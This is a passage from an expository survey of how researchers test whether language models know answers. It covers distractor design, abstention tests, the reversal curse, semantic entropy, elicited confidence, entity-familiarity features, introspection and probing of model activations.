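The same thing happens on a smaller scale in medicine. *CLEAR* (2026) started with one wrong option per question and added the others one at a time. Each addition lowered accuracy, even for GPT-5.2, which had scored over 90% with a single wrong option.

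Which wrong options a test includes can matter more than how many. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took groups of five questions about the same passage from a reading test, QuALITY, and put all their options into one list of 20. The model had to match each question with its answer. A model that recognizes the right answers should score just as well in this format, provided that no option answers two questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3%, and the older, smaller Qwen2.5-7B fell from 70.4% to 46.7%. The researchers attribute the loss to the ordinary format, which lets models earn credit by eliminating options. They ran the models with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

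The longer prompt might have caused the fall in scores, so they also built lists of 20 options in which every wrong option was the right answer to a question about some other passage. Five models averaged 84.2% on these lists, compared with 75.8% with four options and 59.6% with the pooled list. Twenty options were easier than four when the wrong ones were far-fetched, as we would expect from Schaffer's television case.

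### Options without the question, and the question without options

A system can also choose the right option for a reason unrelated to the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models the options from three multiple-choice tests without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, the model did better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by as much as 33 percentage points.

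Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to spot. The longer lists therefore lowered the score from guessing but gave a trained model more clues.

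The right answer to a multiple-choice question may differ noticeably from the other options. A model that picks it for that reason can tell it apart from the others, but this is no evidence that the model knows the answer. Since a model that does know the answer would make the same choice, a tester has to vary the possible reasons for the choice separately, for example by rewriting the wrong options so that one of them stands out instead.

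Models do not necessarily use a shortcut just because it works. Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone without special training, and 41% with it. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) extracted 820 questions from existing commonsense tests to check whether 12 models over-rely on the options. They found no sign of this when the models could also see the question. This is some reassurance about the models of 2024, though it covers only commonsense questions.

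Chandak and colleagues also tested models without the options. The model wrote its own answer, and a second model compared it with the correct one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, accuracy dropped by over 20% across models, and the best model they tested in 2025 scored 60%. They also compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice and written answers on a set of mathematics problems. When only one of the two was correct, it was the multiple-choice answer 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model wrote the correct answer but chose the wrong option.

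Removing the options can change the question. "Which of these rivers is longest?" has no answer without the list, and other questions have several good answers, only one of which is on the list. Chandak and colleagues therefore used only questions that human annotators judged to be specific and to have a single answer, which eliminated more than half of the original set. Even for these questions, the options give a model information. Chandak and colleagues observed models trying again when their answer was not on the list. For example, a model that calculates 41 but finds only 14, 24, 42 and 52 can tell that it made a mistake.

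### When the right option is missing

A system that recognizes the right answer should also detect when that answer is missing from the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 of the questions. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 93% to 84% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 81% to 43%. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports a similar fall, from about 63% to 28.5%.

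Some of these models may never have known the original answers. To allow for this, Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, separately examined questions that a model had answered correctly in all of several runs. They deleted the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro and told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining. On the questions that each model had always answered correctly, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1-nano 45.5%.

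Kim and Jung screened out questions where a remaining option might also be right, but they may have missed a few. The instructions also made a large difference. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 12.8% of the time when the prompt explained that there might be no valid option, and 23.5% when it mentioned only the penalty. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect.

A model's ability to reject a list of options depends on which wrong options it contains. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only right choice. When the other options were random, the models chose it 93% to 100% of the time. When the other options were the question's own wrong answers, they chose it 79% to 88% of the time on HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test, but only 7% to 37% of the time on ECtHR, which uses human rights cases. A tester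 who used only random options would conclude that these models can almost always tell when the answer is missing.

A model that chooses a wrong option may still be able to tell it from the right one, and a different test format may reveal this. Eltahir and colleagues deleted the right answers to some QuALITY questions and asked the same questions in different formats. When only the instructions mentioned "none", Qwen3-8B chose one of the options for 97.5% of the questions with no right answer. When "none of these" was a printed option, the model chose it for 54.3% of those questions, compared with 18.9% of the questions whose right answer was present. The model could therefore partly tell the two kinds of question apart, and the first format had hidden almost all of this ability.

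### The same fact in other words

Other tests keep the fact and change the wording. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rephrase questions so that other models would make errors, while keeping the meaning the same. A separate model checked that the meaning had not changed. The researchers then rephrased questions that each model had first answered correctly on PopQA, a factual test.

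| Model | Wrong after one rephrasing | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7–8% | 13–18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44–50% | 57–65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30–38% | 77–82% |

The ranges cover two sizes of the rephrasing model. Yu and colleagues trained it to find failures, so a user's own rewording would probably cause fewer. Some errors may also have little to do with wording, since a model that samples its answers can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Repeating the original question five times would show how many errors occur without any rewording.

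In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested more ordinary changes in wording. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, once in wording close to the source and once in more natural wording. In 104 statistical comparisons, they found no significant effect of phrasing on the distribution of scores. This is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, because answers to individual questions can change without changing the overall scores if a new wording turns as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong.

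Calderon and colleagues build this kind of stability into their definition of knowing. A model knows a fact only if it correctly answers each of four questions about it more than half the time, with two phrasings of a direct question and two of a reversed one. The paper uses a much easier standard for whether a model has the fact stored, which it calls encoding. A model encodes a fact if it gives the right answer when the prompt includes the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, in either of two formats. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed the test for knowing on roughly a quarter to a third of them.

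### The same fact in the other direction

"Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" and "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son" are true in the same states, so by the formal rule for knowledge, a system that knows one knows the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often answer in only one direction. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time. Given the name of one of those parents, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

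Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained, so "The Reversal Curse" also reports training GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text gave the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training text gave the name first and the model was then prompted with the description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Yet models could easily reverse such a statement when it appeared in the prompt.

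*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a reversal test is fair only if the original fact supports the reversed question. A person has one biological mother, but a mother may have several children, so "Who is her child?" can have more than one right answer.

The gap is smaller in newer models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, without written reasoning, answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reversed ones about facts it had encoded. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

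A model that fails a reversed question may never have learned the link in that direction, or it may have stored the link and failed to retrieve it. For the invented facts, the first explanation is more natural. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on forward statements leaves the weights needed for the reverse link at zero, so that model has no reverse link to retrieve.

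Calderon and colleagues argue that current models mostly fail at retrieval. When they offered four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognize answers that they had failed to produce. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could choose the right option using only the forward link. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is one of the options. A model that has stored only the link from Oasis to the Boardwalk could check where each of the four bands started, without having to search among all bands.

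The effect of written reasoning is better evidence. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. The facts needed no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think reasoning mainly helps the model find what it has stored. But a model could still be listing candidates and testing each one in the forward direction, which would retrieve the fact without any stored reverse link. By Sunehag's definition, such a model knows the answer only when it is allowed a lot of work.

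Training that fixes the problem may still leave the two directions stored separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained to answer in both directions. Internal measurements were more consistent with two separate entries for each fact than with a single entry that works in both directions. Correct answers in both directions therefore show that a model can make both discriminations, but not that it stores one fact.

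### Which answers count as the same

When there are no options, a tester has to decide which differently worded answers agree. One widely used method is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues added a version in 2024 that needs only the text of the answers. It works as follows:

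1. Ask the model the same question several times.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A second model usually makes this judgement.
3. Let p(c) be the share of answers in group c, and compute −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where the sum runs over all the groups.

The result is zero if every answer has the same meaning, and it rises as the answers spread over more groups. The original version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to the answers in it, not by how often those answers came up.

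Suppose the question is when the Berlin Wall fell, and ten samples give "1989" four times, "9 November 1989" four times and "10 November 1989" twice. The correct date is 9 November. "9 November 1989" entails "1989", but not the reverse, so the standard rule puts these two answers in different groups.

| Rule for grouping | Sizes of the groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer entails the other | 4, 4, 2 | 1.52 bits |
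| Same year | 10 | 0 bits |
| Same day, leaving out answers that give only the year | 4, 2 | 0.92 bits |

Whether the model seems certain depends on the grouping rule. If the question was about the year, the ten answers agree, and the standard rule reports a disagreement that does not matter. If it was about the day, four of the answers are true but incomplete, and two are wrong. The answer "1989" covers 365 cells of the day question's partition instead of picking out one. A grouping rule therefore needs to match the question's partition, and the answers alone are not enough to identify it.

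A more lenient tester might group two answers whenever either entails the other. "1989" would then belong with both "9 November" and "10 November", although those two contradict each other. The order of the answers could also matter if the tester used the procedure in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), which compares each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. If "1989" came first and represented its group, both days would join it, but if "9 November" came first, "10 November" would start its own group. Requiring entailment both ways avoids these problems, as long as the model that judges entailment makes no mistakes.

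Later methods make the strictness adjustable. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) groups answers by a numerical measure of similarity, with a threshold that controls how broad the groups are. Kernel language entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) compares with the older measures, uses degrees of similarity instead of sharp boundaries. It can treat "1989" as closer to "9 November 1989" than to "1991". But similar answers can still disagree, as "9 November" and "10 November" do, and a historian may need to tell them apart.

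Graders of single answers face the same choice. Calderon and colleagues marked answers that were correct at a different level of detail separately and left them out of the score. Fewer than 5% of answers were of this kind or impossible to grade, so the decision hardly affected their results, but it would matter much more on a test with many questions about dates.

No grouping rule tests whether the answers are correct. If all ten samples were "1991", the entropy would be zero under every rule in the table, as it would be for a program that always prints "B".

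## Self-reports of knowing and not knowing

Testers can also ask a system whether it knows the answer. In the partition model, a system always knows whether it knows an answer, so one might expect it to report this correctly.

However, this shows only that the local state contains enough information for a correct report, and something still has to produce the report. Suppose an engineer adds a lamp to the valve controller, and a lit lamp means "I know which valve is open". The lamp should light on red and stay dark on amber, but the engineer could just as easily wire it to stay lit all the time. To wire it correctly, the engineer also has to find out facts outside the controller, such as whether C is welded shut.

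A self-report is a system's statement about whether it knows an answer, or a probability that a tester elicits from it. In this section, a system distinguishes questions whose answers it knows from those whose answers it doesn't if its self-reports differ between the two groups. Evidence based on differences in a model's activations is labeled as such.

### How to score a report

Suppose a system knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and reports on all of them as follows.

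| | Says "I know" | Says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer (60) | 50 | 10 |
| Does not know it (40) | 20 | 20 |

Of its 70 claims to know, 50 are right, or 71%. Yet it claims to know half of what it doesn't know.

The 71% figure depends on how hard the test is. If the system knows only 30 of the next 100 answers, but still says it knows five-sixths of the answers it knows and half of those it doesn't, it makes 25 right claims and 35 wrong ones, so 42% of its claims are right. On the first test, a program that always says "I know" would be right 60% of the time without distinguishing what it knows from what it doesn't.

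To fill in such a table, a tester needs a separate way to decide what the system knows. Researchers usually count an answer as known if the system gets it right in most attempts. Peggy memorized the right answer sheet but can't tell that it is the right one, so under this rule she would lose a mark for honestly saying "I don't know". Under a stricter rule, such as Calderon and colleagues' requirement that a model answer four versions of a question, some claims to know an answer that had been marked right would be marked wrong.

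Reports can also be probabilities. A system is calibrated if it answers about 70% of questions correctly when it reports 70%, and likewise for every other number. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported probability and the actual share of right answers. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen known question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a system that can't tell the two apart and 1 for one that always can. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between each report and the outcome, counted as 1 for known and 0 for unknown, so lower is better.

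For the same 60 known and 40 unknown answers, four ways of reporting compare like this:

| Report | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% for every known answer, 80% for every unknown one | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |
| The statements in the first table, read as 100% and 0% | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| The same statements, read as 71% and 33% | 0 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

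The first system is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. The second looks badly overconfident, but a user who had seen its record could treat 80% confidence as a sign that the answer is wrong, and would always be right. The last two rows show that a listener can correct for a system's overconfidence without improving its discrimination.

### P(True) and P(IK)

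Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defined two elicited probabilities of this kind. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the first P(True), the probability a model gives to a particular proposed answer being correct. They obtained it in three steps:

1. Ask the model a question and sample an answer.
2. Show the model the question and that answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
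3. Read off the probability the model gives to "(A)".

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated without showing it a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question, then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two-thirds. P(IK) concerns the model's own ability to answer, whereas P(True) concerns whether a proposed answer is correct, regardless of who proposed it.

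The largest model in the study, with 52 billion parameters (weights), was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options but had more trouble judging its own answers. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved the model's calibration more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were better at classifying answers as right or wrong when the answers were sampled from smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible. A test that uses wrong answers from other sources can therefore overstate how well a model checks its own. On short-answer tasks, the model judged a proposed answer better when the prompt also listed several others it had sampled.

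P(IK) worked well on the kind of question the researchers trained it on and less well on other kinds. The table gives its AUROC for the largest model.

| Test | After training on trivia only | After training on four kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

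The four kinds of task were the first four in the table, so the mathematics problems were new to both versions. Calibration worsened more than discrimination did. After training on trivia alone, the model gave uniformly low scores to the story passages, including those it could complete.

P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context. Misleading hints about mathematics problems partly fooled the model.

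Even an ideal P(IK) would measure something weaker than the criterion in the first section. Kadavath and colleagues mention the example of asking for a composite number (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100, which a random guess gets right about three times in four. The controller that prints "B" on amber is nearly always right without knowing that B is open, and a calibrated P(IK) for it would be 98%.

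These results came from models trained only to predict text. After further training on human preferences, which developers use to make models helpful, a model's multiple-choice probabilities looked very poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With only two options, such as true and false, changing the temperature doesn't change how the questions rank by probability, so it can fix calibration but not discrimination.

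### Claiming more than the evidence supports

Users mostly see words instead of probabilities. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tests whether eight models choose words that fit their evidence, using stories much like the valve plant example. In one, somebody has hidden a toy in a red, a green or a blue box. If the story rules out only the red box, the toy "may" be in the blue one. If it also rules out the green box, the toy "has to" be in the blue one. A model that can tell the two situations apart should choose the right wording in both.

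| Model | Single answers right | Both answers in a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% |

Qwen2-7B's two figures imply that it got exactly one answer right in nearly every pair, just as a program would if it always printed the same word. In all four model families, accuracy was higher when the evidence settled where the toy was. The models had only two expressions to choose from, so most of their mistakes were claims of certainty when the toy could still have been in another box. The larger models made few such mistakes, but these stories give all the evidence in a few sentences, so a model that uses "may" correctly here could still be wrong about which facts it has learned.

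Abstention tests come closer to that. When Kim and Jung deleted the right options, even GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes picked a wrong one, in effect falsely claiming that the list contained the answer. Their error rates fill only one row of the scoring table, and a model that always abstained would score a perfect 0%. Eltahir and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with "none of these" listed as an option, and their results fill both rows. The model picked an answer for about 81% of the questions whose right answer was listed and 46% of those whose right answer was missing, close to the invented system's 83% and 50%. Such rates vary with the instructions, so a model's rate of false claims means little without the prompt used to measure it.

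### Familiar names

Part of what makes a model decline to answer seems to be a signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the names in between.

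They then used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's activations down into a few components from a very large set. Some components were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same components did this for all four kinds of name. One responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the song title "Turquoise Submarine", while another responded to "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". So at least the model's activations differ between known and unknown names.

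To find out whether the model uses this difference, Ferrando and colleagues altered the activations directly. They asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown names and made three changes:

- Strengthening the "unknown" component made the model refuse almost every question.
- Strengthening the "known" component made refusals slightly less common.
- Altering the weights so that no part of the network could produce the "unknown" component made refusals much rarer.

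Strengthening a component meant adding a pattern about twice as large as the activations, which may push the model into conditions that never occur in ordinary use. The third change is better evidence because it removes the signal instead of exaggerating it. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The components also affected fact retrieval. When the "unknown" component was strengthened, later parts of the network drew less information from the name, even when the name was familiar.

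Strengthening the components had a much smaller effect on the model's explicit reports, moving its answers only slightly in the expected direction. When the researchers asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "Yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. Its activations separated known from unknown names better than its answers did.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. When the model is asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, components for known entities activate and suppress this default, so it answers. It declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the components for known answers, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays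 chess.

Anthropic reports that the same error can occur without any interference. The model may recognize a name but know nothing else about the person. If the signal for a known entity suppresses the default anyway, the model makes up a plausible answer. In the terms of the first section, the signal sorts questions by name, but "Do I know this person's birthplace?" requires a finer division. Ferrando and colleagues could not measure how common this problem is because of how they selected names. They counted a name as known if the model got as few as two facts right, however many others it got wrong. They also discarded names with only one right fact, where familiarity is likely to be most misleading.

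A model can also recognize a name and still get a fact about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a follow-up in several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and altering the components for familiar names still affected its answer. These components evidently respond to a familiar name whether or not the model has the right fact about it.

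A model can also make the opposite error, denying that it knows something it does know. In preliminary experiments described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it correctly answered 3√3 without that instruction. As a preschooler, it still gave the square root of 25. Components related to children speaking contributed to the denial, as did one related to the problem's difficulty. A tester would mark the denial as an error, but it fits the character the model was playing, so a model's "I don't know" can reflect a role as well as missing information.

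### Privileged access or general cues

People seem to be able to learn about their own minds in a way that nobody else can, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a person who can tell that they are hungry without watching what they eat. A model's report that it knows an answer might similarly depend on its own internal state. Or the model might be judging that the question looks easy, which any other model could also do.

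Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2022. They trained P(IK) for two models, A and B, of the same size and design but with different training text, and compared the questions that only one of them could answer.

| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right (650) | Questions only B got right (826) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

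Of the two sets of questions, each model gave higher scores to the one it could answer, so the scores reflected more than how hard a question is for models in general. The difference was only about six percentage points. Training each model to predict the other's successes gave a less consistent result. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two predicted A's successes equally well.

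In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to behaviour by asking models, for example, whether their reply to a given prompt would be an even number, or what its second character would be. Without special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. The researchers then trained one model on its own behaviour and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. For example, Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate about itself than GPT-4o was about it, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly.

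This is good evidence that the trained models used something besides the examples. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might work out its reply internally and then report a property of it. That would give it a narrow advantage over other models. The method failed for long outputs such as stories, and the trained models did no better on related tests of self-awareness. Predicting the second character of an answer is also different from judging whether the answer is correct, since a model could predict perfectly that it would say "1991" without recognizing that the year was wrong.

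*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that Binder and colleagues' models needed special training before they showed much sign of introspection. It asks models without such training about language, for example whether a sentence is grammatical. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements tracked its own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

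The dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comşa and Shanahan proposed a lightweight definition, under which a model introspects when it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helps to cause the description. They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then say whether its temperature setting was high or low.

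In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) give the example of a nurse or anyone else who takes a sleeping patient's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. The patient correctly reports that he has a fever, and the fever caused his report, but he has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation.

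The experiments used four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being told to write a factual sentence. In a second experiment, models were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

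Temperature, however, is hard for a model to report, because the software applies it after the network has computed its scores. For any given text, the activations are the same at every setting. Unless the prompt mentions the setting, a model can only infer it from the text, which other models can also read. Song and colleagues found that models were no better than other models at judging their own sentences, although being able to compute how probable each word was might have helped them. Whether a model has learned a fact does affect its activations, so the failure with temperature doesn't show that a model can't use its internal state to report what it knows.

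A more direct test is to change the model's internal state and leave the text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey used concept injection, adding a concept's activation pattern to a model while it runs and asking whether it notices anything. The prompt contains no trace of the concept, so another model couldn't detect the injection by reading it. A follow-up, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), accepts Lindsey's work as a demonstration of privileged access but argues that the ability doesn't depend on which concept is involved. If so, a model may be able to tell an altered state from a normal one but not from another altered state. That ability would be too coarse for reporting which facts it knows.

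Researchers have not settled whether models have privileged access to their own internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence as mixed. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple internal signals. It leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training, and suggests testing this by training a different model to predict the first model's reports.

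A model that judges difficulty from general cues will be right about whether it knows the answer to many questions, because what is hard for one model is often hard for another. For someone who only wants to know which answers to trust, it may not matter whether a report comes from these cues or from the model's own state. But the model will misjudge facts that most models know and it doesn't, or the reverse. On those questions, its report improves on an outsider's guess only if it depends on the model's own state. A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may also draw on general knowledge instead of the process it used. Anthropic found that Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the 1, the standard method in school textbooks.

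### "Know" and "believe"

A listener interpreting a model's "I know" or "I believe" has to assume that the model uses the two verbs differently. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families on these words. They collected 500 true sentences from reference works, altered each to make a false counterpart, and inserted all 1,000 into 13 kinds of question.

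One kind of question has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" The answer is yes whether or not p is true, since the speaker has just stated the belief. The models confirmed the belief 92.1% of the time when p was true, but only 54.4% of the time when p was false. For example, GPT-4o replied that it could not determine whether a user believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, although the user had just said so. When someone else held the false belief, as in "James believes that p", accuracy was 80.7%.

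The models seem to have confused whether p is true with whether the speaker believes it. The two questions can have different answers, because a person can believe something false. The gap between "I" and "James" suggests that the wording contributed too. It is odd to ask someone else what you believe, and a model trained to correct users' mistakes may treat the question as a request to check the fact.

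Knowledge, unlike belief, requires truth, and Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a robust grasp of this. In their tests, accuracy was 92.1% on "I know that p. Is it true that p?" and 85.7% on a plain question about p, but the difference is hard to interpret. The researchers defined a correct answer to the "I know" version only when p was true, because it is unclear how one should respond to a claim to know something false. A program that always answered "yes" would score 100% on that version. The models' higher accuracy on it could mean that they understood that knowledge requires truth, or only that they agreed more readily with a confident speaker.

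Li and colleagues also tested verbs such as "know" and "believe" in controlled stories, and found that models reported facts better than beliefs. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Neither tested whether a model is right more often when it says "I know" than when it says "I believe". That would require sorting its answers by verb and scoring each group separately.

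## Measurements inside the model

Most of the tests so far score a model's output, such as the option it chooses or its claim to know. A tester with access to the weights can also record the model's activations and look for differences between right and wrong answers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is correct. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, so it can detect only fairly simple patterns.

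In this section, a model discriminates between two answers when its local state, meaning its activations, is different for each. This is true of almost any two answers, so the difference matters only if it is related to which answer is right.

### Truth probes

The first probes of this kind judged one statement at a time. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, recount that in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers to detect false statements from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues found patterns corresponding to truth without using labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark then described a linear arrangement, in which a weighted sum of the activations separates true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues later reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while writing a wrong one.

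Researchers disagree about how well such probes work on new kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that they carried over well, for instance to logical variations of the original statements and to question answering, though it suggests that some models lack a clear pattern for truth. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reworded statements without changing their meaning, so that they looked less and less like the models' training text. It tested two kinds of probe and P(True), the model's own probability that a proposed answer is correct, on four model families. It concludes that the separation between true and false statements depends on superficial resemblance to familiar text. Both results could hold if probes work on new topics and logical forms but not on unusual wording.

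Classifying single statements is also weak evidence of knowledge because a probe may be detecting only whether the topic is familiar. Suppose a tester collects one answer from a model to each of 100 questions, and the model is usually right about familiar topics and wrong about obscure ones. A probe that detected only familiarity would give most of the right answers high scores and most of the wrong ones low scores. But it would give "Berlin" and "Hamburg" the same score as answers to a question about Germany's capital.

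Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inside-Out* that the success earlier work found in classifying statements may come from a representation of uncertainty rather than knowledge of the fact. They add that recognizing a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one. For example, on amber, the valve controller can rule out A without knowing which valve is open.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations for the question alone. Probes that read a different model's activations generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own. This is likely because the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations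 gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The overall pattern also held for a larger model, Qwen-3-32B. Much of what such a probe detects is therefore how hard the question is, though part of the signal is specific to the model, at least for facts.

A probe can also detect where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to tell whether a model had taken a name from the prompt or from memory. The best probes were nearly always right about the source, but an answer from the appropriate source could still be wrong.

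### Ranking rival answers

Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of familiar topics by comparing several answers to the same question. Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Their definition considers every phrasing of the question, every phrasing of the right answer ("Paris", "the city of Paris") and every plausible wrong answer, meaning any other city under any of its names. A scoring method S gives a number to each combination of question and answer. For one phrasing q of the question,

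K(q) = (number of pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of all pairs),

where each pair contains one right answer and one plausible wrong one. K for the fact is the average of K(q) over all phrasings. A model has full knowledge of the fact, relative to S, if K = 1, so that every right answer beats every wrong one under every phrasing.

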